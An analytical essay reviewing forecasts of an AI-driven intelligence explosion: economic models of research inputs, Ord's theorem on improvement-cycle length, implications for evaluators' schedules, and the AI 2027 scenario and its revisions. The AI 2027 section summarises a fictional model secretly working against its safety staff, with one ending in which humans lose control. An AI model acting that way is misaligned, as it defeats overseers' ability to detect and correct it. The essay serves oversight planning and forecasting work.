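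A ρ of −0.4 would also rule out Davidson and Houlden's main result. Making three years of progress in one year requires an average sixfold software speed-up, and at that ρ even an unlimited supply of researchers could barely provide it.

Davidson replies that the manufacturing figures come from places where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, and that nobody knows whether the formula still works when labour grows 900-fold. The figures also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would get smarter and think faster too. He finds the implied limits hard to believe, because superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and make every part of the system more efficient. They could also test ideas on small models first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

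I think Davidson's best reply is that researchers ultimately need experiments rather than compute, and when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and a company needs more chips to run more of them. Davidson points out that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

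That reply doesn't cover improvements that work only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that algorithmic progress has so far helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case of this pattern, better algorithms would stop making AI more capable once training compute stopped growing. But the pattern may exist only because researchers expected to have more compute each year and so looked for algorithms that suit large models.

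Data could settle some of this but hasn't yet. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements in research. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare the results, though they admit this would be expensive.

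Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would let an explosion start before compute limited it. In 2025 he estimated a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defined as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware.

### How much anyone knows about r

Davidson and Houlden call their simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn of "garbage in, garbage out". That warning applies to their value for r, because the median of 1.2 is only a little above the point where progress stops accelerating. They reached this median through five adjustments, one of which doubled r to allow for more capable models, based on experiments with toy models and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the median would be about 0.6.

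Historical data also leave r uncertain. Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024, and Davidson and Houlden list values from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for automated problem solvers. For AI, a simple estimate of r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives an r of 1. But they also cite estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold, for all stages of development. If inputs still triple, r could be from about 0.4 to 2.1.

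In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, objects to treating software as a single quantity. Models like Forethought's imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates efficiency (how much research AI does with a given amount of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

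In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow research down. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happened in 49% of his simulations. It never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

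Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so his 49% figure isn't independent evidence about compute bottlenecks. His result does show that measuring how quickly frontier models are becoming more efficient would be very useful. AI companies have much of the data needed for this measurement, and overseers could ask for it.

### Is today's loop strong enough?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, accepts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects rapid progress. But he argues that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He says better scores don't carry over fully to real research, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources as ideas get harder to find. He adds that he might be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated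 AI.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to the model from Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate a smaller gap than Naam does. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

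To estimate the real figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from AI in 2026, and the uplift in early 2025 may have been close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The loop would therefore have to be less than twice as strong as it is.

That calculation depends heavily on the uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. If research effort had grown only 1.4-fold, each point would have added about 2%, and the loop would need to be roughly seven times stronger, which is within Naam's range. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, above the threshold.

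In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They list several things that could end an acceleration early, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

These estimates don't directly contradict Davidson and Houlden, who start their simulation after AI has taken over all the research. Naam, like Cunningham and colleagues, is measuring a loop that still depends partly on people. That loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough once AI can do the remaining tasks. Naam's case is a good reason to doubt that an explosion has already begun, but a weaker reason to think one won't follow full automation.

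### Davidson's update of November 2026

Naam wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) examined each step of the feedback loop to see what METR's estimate should change.

Davidson changed his view most on how much research labour a more capable model provides. Quality-adjusted labour at Anthropic had grown quickly while scores on the capabilities index rose by only about two years' worth of progress. He had expected a rise of that size to add much less labour, and now considers the link between capability and labour much stronger.

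He changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour can drive research without extra compute. Progress at Anthropic sped up even though training compute didn't grow any faster, which counts against the most extreme view, that more labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. But a doubling of the pace can't test the more moderate view that compute will limit progress at several times today's pace. By Davidson's formula, a ρ of −0.4 would allow a sixfold speed-up, so a twofold one is compatible with both Erdil and Barnett's objection and Forethought's simulation.

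The last link is how much capability improves for a given amount of research. Some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier, so Davidson now thinks this link is a bit stronger too. He says people who doubt AI's contribution should raise their estimate of this link the most. If progress did get faster and AI labour wasn't the reason, research must have become more productive, unless hiring or growth in experiment compute also sped up.

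Overall, Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but he writes that "It could still go either way." He also points out that AI progress would become much faster after full automation even if it didn't keep accelerating. In the earlier example with r at 0.6, the eightfold speed-up fades with every doubling, but software would double six times in the first 16 weeks, compared with about once at the old pace.

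## How the length of an improvement cycle limits speed

Forethought's simulation treats progress as continuous, so every gain in software immediately makes AI a slightly better researcher and brings the next gain sooner. In practice, improvements come in rounds, because someone has to design a change, test it and often train a new model before it can help find the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord finds that the most explosive kind of growth depends mainly on generation time (the length of one round) and much less on the size of the gains.

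### Solomonoff's series

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. They would help make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing would buy more machines. Ord simplifies the idea. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making chips faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The researchers run on those chips, so they now think twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

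2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. On a graph, the curve gets steeper and steeper as it approaches a vertical line at year four, called a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians also call this a singularity.

Solomonoff's own equations assumed that human researchers would keep working and that growth would depend on how much people spent on machines. They reached infinity after anywhere from about 4½ to 21½ years. He concluded that the equations would stop being valid before then, but he still expected the research community to grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years of his middle case. Yudkowsky had used a similar series, but wrote in a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, that it only illustrated feedback. Sandberg (2009) defends such models in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, arguing that they can fit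 growth well for a time, even if something else takes over before the singularity.

### Ord's theorem

The roboticist Hans Moravec studied how much feedback a singularity needs. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to the world's knowledge. Total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, and if computers produce the new knowledge, computing power reaches infinity in finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that any exponent above 1 also produces a singularity, though it comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1. Only a narrow range of equations gave faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity.

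These equations are continuous, and Ord shows that the result changes when improvement comes in rounds. Take the squared rule, with capability starting at 1 and one round lasting three months. In the continuous version, capability reaches infinity after exactly three months. If the gain arrives only at the end of each round, capability rises by its own square every three months:

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

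That is an 1,806-fold rise in the first year and a further 1,807-fold rise in the next three months. But with a fixed cycle, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and a finite number plus its square is still finite, so the curve can get extremely steep but never has a vertical asymptote.

Ord's theorem covers cycles of any length. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the lengths of the rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ are the gains in capability, then capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

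ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

For capability to grow past any limit in a finite time, infinitely many rounds of improvement have to fit into that time, and their gains have to add up to more than any limit. If the rounds stay too long, only finitely many will fit, however large the gains are. If the gains shrink too fast, their total stays limited even after infinitely many rounds. Gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, for example, would never raise capability by more than 2.

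Shorter rounds aren't enough to produce a singularity, either. Suppose the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3, so that round n takes 12/n months. The first ten rounds take about 35 months, the first 100 take 62 and the first 1,000 take 90. Every tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds roughly another 28 months, so the total time has no limit and there is no singularity. If round n took 12/n^1.01 months, the total time would be finite, and a singularity could occur even if the gains from each round were small and shrinking. But it would be about 100 years away, so a vertical asymptote doesn't guarantee that anything happens soon.

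### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasters usually report doubling times, which combine how long a round takes with how much it achieves:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth factor in that round)

A one-second loop that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second loop that quadruples it. In the squared example, capability doubles in the first round, so the doubling time is 13 weeks. In the fourth round it grows 43-fold, so the doubling time falls below two and a half weeks. Someone who saw only the doubling times would think the curve was heading for a vertical asymptote, although every round still took three months.

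The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but a new chip design takes much longer to reach data centres. Computing power can grow faster than designs change because manufacturers can sell more chips without designing new ones. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicted that an Nvidia system announced for 2027 wouldn't be installed in bulk until 2029.

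Generation time also differs from the interval between releases. A village can have a birth every month even though a human generation takes decades. Similarly, a company could start a three-month training run every month and finish a new model every month. But nobody can use a model to help design its successor until that model exists, so each improvement cycle would still take at least three months.

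### Why cycles can't shrink forever

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In the fastest loop he describes, an AI rewrites the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, which can take seconds. He expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take longer but can change a model a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement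 learning, which happens later. Overseers who tracked only the loss could therefore miss a loop running much faster than pretraining.

Full retraining takes months. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest pretraining runs and infers a gap of five to six months between two recent OpenAI base models. The slowest loops involve hardware. For example, Ord says it could take decades to find a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips.

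Training is only part of an improvement cycle. Researchers first have to run experiments to find out what works, and these used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Collecting data could take time too, though Forethought doubts that a shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

Testing new models also takes time. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and hardening the system against attacks. Testing is the only delay a company can choose to skip. If staff use a model that is still being tested to build its successor, the tests delay the release but don't lengthen the improvement cycle.

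Training runs have actually been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A company that wants a model by a certain date gets more computation if it starts training earlier, but it then has to use older algorithms and chips. For a run of length L, with algorithms and chips together improving at a continuous rate g, the effective compute is proportional to:

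L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. By Epoch AI's figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Together these make g about 1.4 a year, so the longest sensible run is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give about one month. Faster progress would give companies a reason to shorten their runs, but the runs would still take time.

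### Retraining from scratch

Davidson examined the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He tentatively concluded that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it, because companies can use better software to shorten training.

His median assumptions imply that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, the company must also halve its training time to double the pace of the whole loop. It can do this with one more doubling in training efficiency, which lets it build an equally capable model with half the computation. The company then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the company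 needs two, so retraining slows acceleration much more.

That calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along. Davidson also simulated a more sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days. He calculated how long capability would then take to reach infinity in the model:

| Doublings needed to double the pace of software progress | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
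|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If training runs start at 100 days, an intelligence explosion takes more than three times as long as it would without retraining. Davidson thinks it is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training has already become much shorter or improvements that don't need retraining turn out to be large. The o3 example is a reason to take the second exception seriously.

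The infinities in the table require training times to fall towards zero. Ord doesn't expect that, and it doesn't happen under Davidson's median assumptions either. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the median limit on software improvement is 11 orders of magnitude. If a training run starts at 100 days and halves in length each time software improves by six doublings, it still takes about a day and a half at that limit.

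### Two schedules for evaluators

Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. He doesn't work out what different cycles would mean for evaluators, but his model makes the comparison straightforward. Suppose two companies each begin with a 12-week round that doubles capability. The first keeps its cycle fixed while its gains grow, and the second keeps its gains fixed while its cycle halves each time:

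| Round | Fixed cycle: length | Fixed cycle: gain | Shrinking cycle: length | Shrinking cycle: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 weeks | 2-fold | 12 weeks | 2-fold |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 4-fold | 6 weeks | 2-fold |
| 3 | 12 weeks | 8-fold | 3 weeks | 2-fold |
| 4 | 12 weeks | 16-fold | 10½ days | 2-fold |
| 5 | 12 weeks | 32-fold | 5 days | 2-fold |

With the fixed cycle, evaluators always have 12 weeks before the next model, but what they learned about the last one becomes a worse guide. Their tests may also become too easy to measure the new model's abilities. Ord notes that the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons go up to only 16 hours of human work. If a fourfold gain raised a model's horizon from 12 hours to 48, evaluators could tell from those tasks that it had passed 16 hours, but not by how far. They would need to build much harder tests before they had a model that could attempt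 them.

With the shrinking cycle, each model is only twice as capable as the last, so existing tests stay useful for longer, but evaluators run out of time to use them. METR usually needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, which barely fits into the fourth round and doesn't fit into the fifth.

Longer reviews would be even more out of date by the time they ended. Suppose the second company's cycle can't fall below one week, and an auditor starts a 16-week review, the length of METR's review of Anthropic, when the first model is finished. By the end of the review, the company will have built eight more models, the last of them 256 times as capable as the one under review. The first company would have built one more model in that time, and it would be four times as capable as the one under review.

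Evaluators facing the shrinking cycle would do better to automate the tests that have to happen every round, and agree beforehand which results should stop the next round, than to test only some of the models. If they skipped three out of every four, each model they tested would be 16 times as capable as the last one they tested, so they would face the large jumps of the fixed cycle as well as the shortage of time.

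Overseers need to know how long the rounds are to tell which schedule they face. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Public data can't replace these reports. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). gw attributes much of this to OpenAI fixing problems with pretraining and applying two years of accumulated research at once. The release dates in the data don't show how long each round of research and training took, so they can't show whether the rounds have become shorter.

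### Fast growth without an asymptote

Overseers can't use the theorem to tell from a few months of data whether an explosion is under way, because a singularity depends on the whole growth curve. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without reaching an asymptote.

An apparent asymptote can also come from the choice of measure. Suppose an evaluator records the average time a system works before making a mistake. As the system approaches perfect reliability on those tasks, this time goes to infinity, but the success rate only approaches 100%. Ord says METR's time horizon behaves similarly. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be worse than people at other things, such as learning from few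 examples.

In the sequence Ord finds plausible, which has no vertical asymptote, progress starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens each round of improvement. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

That faster exponential has no asymptote, but it could still be too fast for any human institution to keep up with. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress would happen every year. Forethought puts the theoretical limit at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so. If it doubled daily, effective compute would grow 1,000-fold in ten days, which is about three years of progress at the recent pace.

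## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Forethought's simulation and Ord's model describe how fast progress could become, but neither gives a start date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates in a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research during 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his group is now the AI Futures Project. To prepare the scenario, the group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They have since revised their forecasts several times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones.

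### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

AI 2027 takes the speed of its takeoff from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and estimated how long it would take to reach each of three later milestones with no increase in training compute. A superhuman coder does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person surpasses the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence surpasses the best humans by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

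| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

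The multiplier is how many times faster software improves with AI's help than without it. The calendar time is the human-only time divided by the multiplier.

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. They gave 25% to a case in which engineers only have to build new training exercises, which would take people about two years. They gave the remaining 60% to a case in which the missing skills need much more compute or a scientific advance, which would take people about five years. They summarised the last two cases as a median of four years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years.

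They then estimated the multiplier. A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times as fast, but experiments would still take time, and people would still choose which ones to run. Fast coding could help in other ways, such as letting one urgent project use all the chips for a while (a factor of 1.5 to 3) or catching bugs before they waste compute (1.2 to 2). Together these guesses gave a multiplier of 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

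Four years of work would take almost ten months with a constant multiplier of 5, and two months with the superhuman researcher's multiplier of 25. If the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 by the same percentage every month, it averages about 12.4, and the work takes just under four months. The median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation was about the same, at 0.3 years.

The multiplier of 25 came from two methods that relied on small informal surveys and gave 24 and 26. Kokotajlo and Lifland also extended the method they had used to estimate the multiplier of 5 to this milestone. It gave 417, which they rejected as too high, and they acknowledge that this is a reason to think 5 is too high as well.

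The later gaps are much less certain. The forecasters estimated that going from an AI that matches the company's best researcher to a superintelligent researcher would take 19 years of research effort. They assumed ten years of effort to match the median researcher and five more to match the best, which increases total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. They put the superintelligent researcher two more increases of that proportion away, at 22.5 and then about 34 years. If the step from median to best had needed ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19. The 80% interval for this gap is 2.3 to 380 years, and for the last gap it is 2.4 to a million years.

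*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that these medians add up to well over a century of human research, which the forecast fits into about a year. Its objection, based on Amdahl's Law, is that the parts of research AI speeds up least will hold back the rest. One answer is that each milestone requires AI to outperform people at every part of the job, so the human-only times already include the hardest skills. But waiting for an experiment isn't a skill, so only the multipliers allow for it, and the multiplier of 250 is extrapolated from a survey of eight people. The scenario also goes from a superintelligent researcher to superintelligence in about a month, while Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes three months.

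### A decision in October 2027

In the story, OpenBrain's safety staff find evidence that its newest model is working against them, and in October 2027 someone leaks this to the press. The government sets up an oversight committee of company and government representatives, which must decide whether to keep using the model. People lose control of AI in the ending where the committee keeps using it, and stay in control in the alternative ending, where the committee slows development.

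When the committee meets, the superhuman researcher has been working for about two months. If the committee decides to continue, the superintelligent researcher arrives one month later and superintelligence two months later. At a multiplier of 25, four weeks of hearings would see as much software progress as people alone would make in 100 weeks, and the multiplier is climbing towards 250. An auditor who began a 16-week review when the superhuman researcher appeared in August would finish at about the time superintelligence arrived.

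The government has a little longer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander says it "wakes up in early 2027". That leaves it less than a year. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force, so officials would have to rely mostly on powers they already had.

OpenBrain can pause for only a limited time without losing its lead, because its competitors are three to nine months behind. A 16-week pause for one review would use up all of a three-month lead, or about 40% of a nine-month lead.

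### What outside forecasters expected

Other forecasters thought that even a much smaller acceleration was unlikely. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records in general forecasting. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean averaging three times the old pace. The median expert put the probability at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%.

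METR also asked how the answers would change if AI beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The groups disagreed far more about consequences. For every extreme event in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

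### Later, then earlier

In May 2025, Eli Lifland moved his dates later after feedback on AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the supplement about when the superhuman coder would arrive. A bigger change came in December, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combined the timing and takeoff forecasts in one model and put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Much of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI would help before that point.

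In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 forecast with what had happened. Measured quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would move the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75%.

By then their forecasts were already getting earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave their April forecasts for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new data led him to estimate that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. He had also changed his judgement of how capable an automated coder must be. He had thought it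 would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier, but it changed the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, and uplift became their preferred measure. They extrapolate uplift minus one, so AI that gives no help counts as zero. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, then gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

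### The update of 10 November 2026

Twelve weeks later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which could do all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

The main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This matches taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

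2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3, which the same calculation converts to a range of 1.2 to 2.4. A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of reaching 1.7 by November was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

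| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
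| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These dates mostly agree, but they aren't independent, because several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic has reported about its own staff. In Davidson's toy model, a software-only explosion leads to superintelligence in about a year, but Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project that such an explosion will happen.

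The last method has a different weakness. It discards at least 96% of the runs because they failed to predict November's speed-up, and bases its 2027 forecast on the rest, which have the most aggressive assumptions. If the model missed the speed-up because its structure is wrong, the remaining runs may have matched it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error without reaching a firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

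The definition of a superhuman AI researcher has also changed. In November, it was roughly AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. The 2025 version required 30 times the speed and 30 times as many copies, so the two sets of dates aren't strictly comparable.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, forecast even faster progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she asked how much more productive researchers must be if AI has doubled the pace of progress.

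If training compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have sped up more than overall progress did, and Cotra uses a software speed-up of two to three times. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Davidson and Houlden do, and that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. The labour uplift must then be the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

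Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If better models keep raising the uplift, and the higher uplift produces still better models sooner, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The result depends on that compounding. At a constant twofold speed-up, one year brings as much progress as two years at the old pace. If the speed-up instead starts at twofold and doubles every three months, one year brings almost 11 years' worth. METR's estimate is evidence about the initial speed-up, but it doesn't show how quickly the speed-up will grow.

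### Objections to the November forecasts

GovAI economist Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, but later had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show how soon AI will surpass experts in other fields. Surpassing them may require data that can only be collected outside AI companies. This objection matters most for the 35–65% forecast, which covers all white-collar work.

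He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers extra compute for experiments. In a model he borrows from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, experiment compute growing at twice its usual rate would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's contribution stayed the same. If total progress doubled, AI and everything else would then account for a factor of 1.6, which is a small but useful correction to 1.7.

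Tadepalli's doubts about the reported uplift are more damaging. By his calculation, even a sevenfold gain in each researcher's speed would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3-fold. But OpenAI's question compared its newest systems with the older GPT-5.2, so the answers don't count whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

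The forecasts are also sensitive to single assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures Model that separates two parts of research taste. One is knowing which small-scale results will hold up in a large model, which developers can check. The other is knowing whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. In this variant, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both improve equally fast, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

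Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the original story with data from inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected in the story are 111 times those OpenAI finds in its own work and 114 times those Google finds. This gap is strong evidence that AI can't yet take over long, messy projects, but weaker evidence against a speed-up, because people can break a long project into short tasks and give most of them to AI.

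A calculator by Davidson estimates how much automating AI research would speed up progress if the gains never compounded. With his quick best guesses as inputs, software progress would be 3.3 times as fast and total progress 2.1 times as fast. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is already about that high, although people still do part of the research there.

### Planning for a date that keeps moving

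Someone who planned an auditing programme around the December 2025 model would have expected AI to be several years away from automating coding. Eleven months later, the group that published the model expected AI to surpass the best human researchers within about a year. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved by a year or more in the 12 weeks from August to November. Overseers who wait for forecasters to settle on a date may not have enough time left to prepare.

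A median date is also the wrong deadline for preparations. The 2025 supplement gave a median of 13 months from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, with a 10% chance of three months or less and a 10% chance that superintelligence wouldn't arrive until after 2100. If overseers needed nine months to hire auditors and negotiate access, they would have four months to spare at the median, but by the supplement's estimates they would be too late in between 10% and 50% of cases.

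Overseers could instead tie their actions to conditions. For example, they might agree to start testing a company's internal models every week once its speed-up passes 1.5. Someone would have to measure the speed-up continuously, though, because the results of an 11-week study could come long after it passed 1.5.

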